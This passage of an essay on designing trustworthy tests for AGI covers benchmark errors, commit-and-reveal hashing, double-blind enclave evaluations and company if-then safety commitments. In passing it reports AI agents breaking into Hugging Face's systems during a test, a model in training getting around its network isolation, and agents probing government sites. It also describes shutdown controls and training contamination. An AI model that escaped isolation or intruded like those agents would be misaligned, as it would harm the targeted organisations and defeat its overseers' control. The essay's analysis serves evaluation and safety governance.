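The secret questions also had more errors than Epoch AI first thought. Epoch AI finished the original 300 problems in February 2025 and added 50 research-level ones, called Tier 4, that June. It originally estimated that 7% to 10% of the problems had errors, according to ValueTheMarkets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third.

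On 12 June, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of the problems. The reference site systems-analysis.ru gives the counts.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

These errors matter because, as Our World in Data explains, a model gets one point if its final answer matches the official one and no points otherwise. If each of the 19 errors in Tier 4 had caused a correct answer to count as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. The real maximum score was probably higher, since some errors won't have changed the expected answer, but it may still have been below a pass mark of, say, 90%.

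Outside readers could probably have found the high error rate much sooner if they had seen more of the problems, but only 12 were public. Suppose Epoch AI had picked 30 at random soon after finishing the set and given them to mathematicians who had not worked on it. If the estimated error rate of 10% had been right, the reviewers should have found about three faulty problems. At the real rate, there would have been about 13, and even careless reviewers would probably have noticed that something was wrong. Reading the 30 problems would have needed weeks of specialists' work, and Epoch AI couldn't simply have sent them out, because OpenAI owned them. Correcting all 350 would still have taken a long time.

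The corrections also make it harder to compare scores over time. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score on Tier 4 was about 5% when it launched in July 2025 and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between the best models. The first score was on the original 50 problems and the second was on the 43 that remained after the correction.

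The errors can't explain much of this rise. The best model of July 2025 scored 5% on the 50 problems, which means two or three correct answers. Even if all of those were among the 31 sound problems, it solved at most about 10% of the sound ones.

OpenAI's special access probably can't explain most of it either. In June 2026, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4. During the 2025 dispute, someone who had advised on the benchmark wrote that Epoch AI was not giving the problems to companies other than OpenAI. If that was still true, Anthropic had come close to the same result without access to the problems. So the models really had become much better at mathematics, but showing this took an argument like this one, which people had to make after the scores came out.

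### Keeping the questions secret and the design public

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend that testers keep a test's content private and publish its design. The content is the questions, the answers and the rules for turning responses into a score. The design is a statement of what the test measures, together with the evidence that it measures this.

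The SAT works roughly this way. The College Board, which runs the test, guards the questions but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Outside specialists also monitor the test. NIST, the American standards agency, does something similar when it tests face recognition software. It often keeps the test images secret even after a round ends, but publishes detailed results. Truong and colleagues rate trust in NIST's test as high, partly because a neutral public body runs it.

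A test labelled as measuring general intelligence may mostly measure something narrower, such as writing code, and outsiders can't notice this if the design is secret. An alarm test that hides even its subject area has this problem, but naming the subject would let developers prepare their systems for it.

The testers could publish a broader description, for example that the system has to learn an unfamiliar job from written instructions and carry it out over several days, that 200 office workers tried the jobs and 70% succeeded, and that no model from before a certain year did. This would tell experts a good deal about what a pass would mean, and a developer who used it to prepare would have to cover a very wide range of jobs. The testers would still have no equivalent of the SAT's strongest evidence, which the College Board gets by waiting to see how students do at university.

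### Commit and reveal

Outsiders also need to know that the testers didn't change the questions or lower the pass mark after seeing the result. The testers can prove this without showing the questions in advance.

The method uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters called its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the hash to the file.

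An alarm test could use hashes as follows.

1. The testers write a file with everything that could affect the result. It contains the tasks, the marking rules, the pass mark, the instructions to the model, the tools it may use, the number of attempts, and how they will treat cheating.
2. They add a long random number, called a salt, and compute the hash of the whole file.
3. Before they test any system, they publish the hash somewhere that records the date and that they can't later alter, such as several newspapers.
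4. They run the test and keep the file secret for as long as systems fail.
5. After a pass, they publish the file and the salt. Anyone can then compute the hash and compare it with the published one.

The salt prevents guessing. If the testers hashed only a pass mark that was a whole percentage, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched. A random salt of 256 binary digits creates too many combinations to try.

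A dishonest tester might try to prepare two files with the same hash, one strict and one lenient, and later publish whichever suited the result. For SHA-256, the best known general method needs about 2^128 attempts. At a trillion attempts per second, that would take around ten billion billion years.

If the hashes match, outsiders know that the file already existed on the date of publication and hasn't changed since. A match doesn't show that the questions were good. If Epoch AI had published a hash of FrontierMath in 2025, an unchanged copy would still have matched in 2026, despite the errors in it. A match also doesn't show that the developer never saw the questions, or that the testers ran the test as they described. The testers can partly deal with this last problem by saving a complete record of the system's answers and publishing its hash before anyone marks them.

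A tester could also cheat with valid hashes by publishing them for 50 different tests, running all the tests, and revealing only the one that gave the desired result. If each test has a 5% chance of a false pass and the errors are independent, an incapable system has a 92% chance of passing at least one. To prevent this, testers should list every hash in one numbered public register and promise to open all the files eventually, including those for tests that no system passed.

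Revealing the test ends its usefulness, because developers can then train on it. This is acceptable after a pass, since the testers would retire the questions anyway. After a fail, the test stays secret, and the public has only a hash and the testers' word. Until the testers open the file, this method doesn't help anyone who suspects that the pass mark is impossible to reach, as it might have been on the original Tier 4.

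### Hashmarks

Hashes can also hide the answers to public questions. Bricman (2023) developed this idea in *Hashmarks* for testing what models know about subjects such as biological weapons, where publishing an ordinary answer key would be dangerous.

Several experts each write questions and hash their own answers. An auditor passes the questions to the other experts, who answer those they are confident about and hash their answers in the same way. The auditor, who never sees a readable answer, throws out any question that too few experts answered or for which their hashes differ, and publishes the rest with the agreed hashes. A developer can then put the questions to a model, hash its answers and see how many match.

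The answers have to be unambiguous, because "sodium chloride" and "sodium chloride." have different hashes. They also have to be hard to guess, because an attacker can find a yes-or-no answer by hashing both words. Bricman therefore uses each question as the salt, so that an attacker has to start again for every question, and chooses a deliberately slow hash function. With his settings, one core of an ordinary processor computes about one hash per minute. Trying 10,000 possible answers to a question would take about a week on one core, but only ten minutes on a thousand. An attacker can also use a language model to list the most likely answers and try those first. Bricman admits that his method offers little protection against this.

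Hashmarks work better for testing dangerous knowledge than for alarm tests. The questions are public, so developers can prepare for them, mark their own models as often as they like and find out which answers were right. Hashmarks also can't mark long pieces of work, which have no single correct hash. Bricman points out that a developer could lie about its score in either direction. He hopes developers will one day be able to prove their models' scores with zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data.

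The experts' cross-checking could still be useful for an alarm test with short answers, because specialists could discover that they disagree about a question without anyone holding the complete answer key. But each specialist would see the others' questions, so one careless specialist could leak many more questions.

### Double-blind testing

Sceptics may also doubt that the questions stayed secret after the testers sent them to the developer's computers. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people have focused on protecting the developer's model and neglected the evaluators' privacy, which makes the evaluators' independence and results harder to trust.

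On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot that protected both the developer and the evaluators. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests in which the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights (the numbers it consists of) and Google couldn't see the evaluators' questions. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial one.

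Both tests ran in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts the data it is working on so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read it. In such a test, the developer and the evaluator first agree on the program that will run the test. The enclave's hardware then issues a signed statement of which program it has loaded. Once both sides are satisfied that it is the agreed program, the developer sends the model and the evaluator sends the questions, each encrypted so that only the enclave can unlock them. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, and the evaluator receives the results.

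The non-profit OpenMined supplied the software, PySyft. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the questions nor the model's responses. Anthropic and the British AI Safety Institute had tried the software across their own systems in 2024, but they used GPT-2, an old public model, and public questions, so neither had a real secret to protect.

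The 2026 pilot used real test prompts. In the first test, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry group MLCommons. In the second, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, which were meant to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026).

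This improves on a contract that forbids the developer to look, but it still requires some trust. The enclave was in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on the chip makers' protections to keep out a company that had physical control of the machines. The pilot also used lists of prompts. An alarm test in which a system works for several days with a web browser would be much harder to seal off, because the operator of every website it visited could learn something about the task.

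Double-blind testing doesn't stop developers from practising on similar questions either. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 private prompts per language for the official test, and another 12,000 public ones for practice. AILuminate provides practice prompts deliberately, because its makers want companies to build safer products, but an alarm test should have none.

The public also sees no more of a double-blind test than of any other secret test, but testers could combine the enclave with published hashes. The agreed program would hash the questions and the model, and the enclave would sign both hashes along with the result. After a pass, anyone could check that the testers had used the questions they committed to beforehand. If the developer had also published a hash of the model it sells, anyone could check that it had submitted the same model.

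### Rival reviewers and retired tasks

People still have to judge whether the questions are good. The testers can ask a few outside experts to read the whole test in confidence, and they should choose experts who disagree with each other. If the panel includes a well-known critic of claims about AGI who agreed before the test that a pass would change her mind, other sceptics will find the result harder to dismiss. A panel of people who were already worried about AI would convince far fewer sceptics.

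The reviewers would try the tasks themselves, look for shortcuts and wrong answers, and each write down what they thought a pass would mean. The testers could publish a hash of these statements with that of the test, so that nobody could change a statement later without being noticed. The reviewers should be free to publish a general verdict at once, including the number of faults they found, and to discuss every question after the test is retired. This would meet much of Davis's objection, though only after a delay.

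Each reviewer also adds to the risk of a leak. At the 2% yearly chance per person assumed earlier, five reviewers over two years add about an 18% chance of a leak. That risk seems worth accepting for such an important test, since FrontierMath shows how many faults can go unnoticed when few outsiders see the questions. A developer's employees would understand the systems best, but they shouldn't be on the panel while their company can still submit a model. The testers could show them retired tasks instead.

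Testers can also release part of a test while keeping the rest secret. Suppose they publish a separate hash for each of 100 tasks. A public lottery then picks ten for the testers to reveal and retire, so they can't choose to reveal only their best tasks. If 20 of the 100 tasks have serious faults, there is about a 90% chance that the ten will include at least one of them. Outsiders would have to be able to spot the faults, and the testers would have to replace the ten tasks.

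A few kinds of task need no secrecy, because nobody knows the answer yet. Epoch AI also tests models on unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the problems since Epoch AI compiled the list. For solutions from its own attempts, Epoch AI links to the model's full working and to a proof in Lean, where these have been published. Lean is a computer language in which a program can check every step of a proof.

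A sceptic can check such a proof without trusting Epoch AI, OpenAI or anyone else involved. But developers can openly train for this kind of mathematics, and a system that solves such problems may be unable to do an ordinary office job. Most work that would show general ability has no equivalent of a Lean proof, so people will have to partly trust the testers and reviewers.

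## Deciding in advance what happens when the alarm sounds

People should agree on how to respond to an alarm test before any system passes it. Once one does, the company whose system passed may lose money if others take the result seriously, and experts who thought AGI was far off will have to change their minds or find fault with the test. They can nearly always find a fault, as the arguments over GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score showed.

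It is reasonable to trust a test somewhat less after a system passes it, because a broken test lets more incapable systems through than a sound one. In the earlier example, people thought there was a 5% chance that the test was broken, and a pass raised the probability that the system was capable from 10% to 69%. The same pass should raise their probability that the test is broken from 5% to about 20%, but the 69% already allows for this. Someone who decides after the pass that the test was 40% likely to be broken from the start would put the probability that the system is capable at only 28%. The higher estimate is fair if they have found a new fault in the test, but not if they simply dislike the result.

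A company that wants publicity may also want a weak pass to count. Written conditions make both kinds of reinterpretation harder.

### What an if-then commitment has to settle

An if-then commitment is a promise to take particular steps if a particular thing happens. A commitment for an alarm test could cover the questions in this table.

| Question | Possible answer | What may happen without an answer |
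|---|---|---|
| Who runs the test? | A named outside body, before the company's own staff start using the model | The company tests late or picks a friendly tester |
| What counts as a pass? | Success on four of five tasks, with either of two agreed harnesses | People argue about which harness counts |
| What if the result is unclear? | It counts as a pass until a second test shows otherwise | Work continues during the argument |
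| Who has to do what? | The chief executive stops the training of larger models and limits access to this one | Everyone expects someone else to act |
| By when? | Within 48 hours, with a second test within 30 days | The response uses up the lead time |
| When do the measures end? | When an outside panel accepts the safeguards or finds that the pass was false | The company resumes when it suits its business |
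| Who can waive them? | Two-thirds of the board, with published reasons | The person under the most pressure makes a quiet exception |

The rule for unclear results may matter most, since early evidence is usually unclear. OpenAI already uses a similar rule for security alarms. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that monitors the company's models during training and testing. If the software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

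The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, describes a central off-switch that OpenAI has since added. A research model needs permission from a service called Control Room before it produces any output, so staff can stop it within 35 seconds of deciding to. If Control Room fails, the models stop too. An alarm test could act more slowly but use the same default, so that work stops unless someone has shown that it is safe to continue.

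People also need to practise responding to the alarm. When OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025, it gave safety drills a lower priority and said it would instead continuously attack its own safeguards to find weaknesses. Such attacks don't show whether a chief executive will stop a profitable project when a tester reports a pass, though a realistic drill might. Repeating the same drill teaches people little, so organisers could change the scenario each time and include awkward ones, such as a pass in the week before a product launch.

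### Borrowing rules from the search for aliens

Astronomers who look for signals from other civilisations have had rules for responding to a detection since 1989, although nobody has confirmed one. The AI researchers Edmon Begoli and Amir Sadovnik suggest copying the astronomers' approach in the last of three essays in *3 Ways to Keep AI on Our Side* (Schneier, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). They propose four steps.

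1. Researchers from fields such as computer science, psychology and philosophy agree on what "general" and "intelligence" mean.
2. They design tests for several kinds of ability, including fast learning, creative problem-solving and goal-directed behaviour. Human IQ tests could provide a starting point.
3. Experts verify any apparent success by agreed criteria, as astronomers do when they check a signal at several observatories.
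4. Everyone follows an internationally recognised protocol for what comes next, including safety measures and a discussion of whether the system has rights.

The essay says little about what such a protocol would contain, but the astronomers' is fairly detailed. In June 2026, they ratified a new version, the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Astronomy-based Search* (2026). A late draft appears in *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025). Under the draft, whoever finds a possible signal first tries to confirm it, ideally with help from other organisations that use different instruments. The discoverers don't have to announce these checks, but they should promptly correct any earlier report of a signal that turns out to be false. Once the investigators agree that the evidence is credible, the discoverers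 report it to the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General, and publish the data. Nobody replies to the signal until there have been international consultations on whether to do so.

In an alarm test, a second team with its own equipment would repeat the test and look for leaked tasks and cheating. If that team confirmed the pass, the testers would tell the public and governments at once. The company would not release the system or train a larger one until outsiders had been able to discuss it, which would be the equivalent of not replying.

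That last rule is the hardest to copy, because an AI company that waits may lose customers to a competitor, whereas an astronomer loses no income by leaving a message unanswered. Astronomers can also take as long as they like over their checks. If AI abilities double every 89 days, they will go through about two-thirds of a doubling during two months of checking, so the second test needs a deadline, and the cheaper precautions should start before then.

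The astronomers' rules are voluntary. Garrett and colleagues decided not to ask institutions to sign them, and the draft leaves the procedure for consultations to a separate agreement. The declaration is good evidence that specialists can agree on a response decades before they need it, but nobody knows whether they would carry it out.

Begoli and Sadovnik admit that the comparison has limits. Contact with aliens could be sudden, whereas people will probably build AGI gradually, and detecting it might take years or even decades. There may be no single day on which a system becomes generally intelligent. A fixed pass mark deals with this by setting a somewhat arbitrary threshold, as the law does by making people adults on their eighteenth birthday.

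### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI had to apply one of its own if-then commitments in August 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI promised that if a model reached this level, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

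An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate appoints its members and makes the final decision. The chief executive can also decide without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access. It also began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent.

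*Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence OpenAI gathered next. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built another version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, a program that runs code in web browsers. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

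On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company planned to release the model broadly but gave no date. OpenAI released it two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) called GPT-6 Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities.

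The people behind an alarm test should copy three things OpenAI did. When it could not rule out the danger, it acted without waiting for confirmation and told the public within a day. It also switched to a new test when the model might have seen the old one.

But the halt was narrower than the wording might suggest. Work on Astra that met the new requirements continued, and only 27 days passed between the first announcement and the broad release. OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise, because the promise applied only until it had specified suitable safeguards. The company itself wrote the requirements, did most of the reported testing, and decided that the safeguards were good enough.

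OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, 11 days after the announcement about Astra, it was still promising changes, which Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Some of the response was therefore still undecided when the alarm sounded.

OpenAI stated the rule more simply in the first version of the framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023. The company could develop a model further only if the model scored High or below with safeguards in place. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, objected that the thresholds were far too high and that a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category. The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 gives this objection some support,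 because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems before OpenAI had rated any model as Critical. The damage was nowhere near the scale described in the post.

### From a cyber threshold to an AGI threshold

A cyber threshold is not a test for AGI, because a system might be excellent at breaking into computers but unable to run a small office for a week. A dangerous cyber ability is also easier to plan for. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, as OpenAI did with Astra, and give the full ability only to people it trusts. General intelligence is useful for almost everything, so there is no short list of requests to block. The response to an AGI alarm would have to focus on the whole system, such as who can use it, what it can connect to and whether the developer may train a larger one.

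OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement is closer to general ability. A model reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up AI research so much that a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024. OpenAI calls the second criterion a lagging indicator, and the faster pace has to last for several months. If it has to last for four, developers will have made about 20 months of progress at the 2024 rate before the alarm sounds. Anyone who wants a warning would need to use the first indicator and decide what a superhuman research scientist must be able to do.

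A company can also change its promises. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a new version of its safety policy that dropped its earlier pledge to pause. This did not break the pledge, since nothing stopped the company from revising its own policy. Commitments need some flexibility because testing methods improve and a threshold can turn out to be badly chosen. The danger is that a company will change a rule just before it would apply.

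METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for AI companies, requires a committee to approve any change to a company's framework at least two weeks before it takes effect. The company publishes the change when it adopts it and keeps links to earlier versions. Training a large model takes much longer than two weeks, so a company could still weaken its rule after seeing promising early results. An alarm commitment could require longer notice and apply the old rule to any model already in training. Only a contract or a law would stop a company from cancelling the commitment entirely.

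### What has moved people so far

In 2021, one writer tried to list the ways people might notice, or fail to notice, that AGI was close. He defined a fire alarm as roughly something that would make 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, the author of a book about AI safety, did at the time. He gave each scenario a probability, but the scenarios could overlap, and he said he had made the numbers up and wouldn't defend them.

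| Scenario | Chance of a real alarm | Chance of another outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Investors put billions into brand new AI companies | 20% | 15% for a false alarm |
| AI companies spend about $100 billion on computing in a year | 20% | 10% for a false alarm |
| AI-written computer worms cause damage | 10% | 60% for major damage that people don't blame on AI |
| AI assistants steal from or threaten their users | 30% | 30% for several well-known cases but no clear alarm |

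None of these is a test, but he did include one, a Turing test with skilled judges and large prizes. In that scenario, which he put at 5%, a system passes but can't do anything dangerous, and people take this as evidence that AI is safe.

Just under three years later, a reader compared the list with what had happened. He thought several scenarios were close to coming true, and that the one in which an AI passes the Turing test without doing harm roughly described the situation with GPT-4. But he found little connection between how serious a warning sign was and how people responded. A possible exception was the spring of 2023, when a public letter, the researcher Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google, and a statement about AI risk signed by industry leaders drew much more attention to safety.

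The events of 2026 are a better comparison, because one company dealt with a serious incident, a test for dangerous abilities and a famous benchmark within a few months.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| July | Its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test | Paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
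| 7 August | Tests could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra | Paused work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | Released the model the same day |
| 20 September | A model in training got limited access to the internet | Stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days |

The last pause was OpenAI's second in three months. The Chinese technology site ITHome links it to a fault in the network settings that let the model get around its isolation (*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, 2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security improvements after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* focused more on how other agents behaved towards government websites.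 Training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet.

Incidents seem to have had the largest effect. In September, GPT-6 Astra got almost full marks on both ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath's hardest problems, but OpenAI didn't cite either result as a reason for a pause. OpenAI changed its rules for model behaviour in October, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* linked the changes to the growing scrutiny that followed the Hugging Face breach.

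The August result shows that a test can lead to action too. The cyber tests had a written response attached and ARC-AGI-3 did not, which is some evidence for deciding in advance. The evidence isn't strong, because OpenAI was already worried after July and a hacking tool is easier to fear than a high score in a video game. OpenAI gave both the incident and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. Anthropic, one of its competitors, delayed the first stage of training for its new leading models by six weeks and said the decision had nothing to do with any security incidents.

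Waiting for incidents would still be a poor substitute for an alarm, because the response tends to address the particular thing that went wrong. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now trains its leading models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It was also still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. These changes are substantial, but most concern what a model can access and how it behaves, and none sets a level of general ability at which OpenAI would stop.

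### Would an alarm start a race?

A public alarm might make things worse by signalling to investors, rival companies and armies that AGI is within reach. The 2021 list gives an 8% chance to a scenario in which military leaders decide that human-level AI is five to ten years away and worth a huge national effort, and it describes that alarm as worse than none.

One reply is that the race has already started. The leading companies see their own test results long before anyone else does, so they would learn less from an alarm than the public and regulators would. This reply is more convincing for companies than for governments, because a government that had paid little attention to AI could start its own programme after a system publicly passed the test.

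Another reply is that the alarm should trigger the same duties for every company. A shared, visible trigger may be enough if each company is willing to pause as long as the others do, because they would all know when to stop. But if each would rather keep going while the others pause, inspections and penalties are needed too.

If a company pauses alone, its disadvantage grows quickly with the length of the pause. Suppose two companies are level, one makes no progress while it pauses, and the other's time horizon doubles every four months. After a two-week pause, the second company's horizon would be about 8% longer. After six weeks it would be 27% longer, and after a year it would be eight times as long. A company might accept the first two gaps for safety or its reputation, but probably not the third. The pauses of 2026 were all short, so they provide little evidence about whether a company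 would stop for a year.

OpenAI's framework already covers the case where a competitor doesn't stop. If another developer releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must confirm what the competitor did, announce the change publicly and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are better than an unlimited exception, but OpenAI again judges the overall risk itself. If every company had the same clause, one careless developer could lead all of them to lower their standards, though their safeguards would still have to be stronger than that developer's.

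By December 2026, OpenAI was calling for common rules. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a proposal by the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a set level. OpenAI argued that shared standards would let companies take precautions without falling behind those that took fewer. It said its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had not known whether other laboratories were applying similar standards. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. A few hours before OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed legislation on the pace of AI development.

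OpenAI wants to base the levels mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is calculated from the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (geometric mean of those probabilities)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If the probability rises to one in four, the perplexity drops to 4, so lower is better. Perplexity falls smoothly as models improve. It doesn't depend on a particular kind of puzzle, so a test based on it is harder to pass by narrow practice. Models could still be trained on the test passages, so the testers would need to keep those secret.

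OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from reasoning step by step. A model could therefore become much better at difficult work without crossing a perplexity threshold. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but it calculated the figures on internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Competitors are unlikely to stop work because of a number that only OpenAI can measure. A shared threshold would require an outside body to test every company's models on the same secret text and on tasks that need reasoning.
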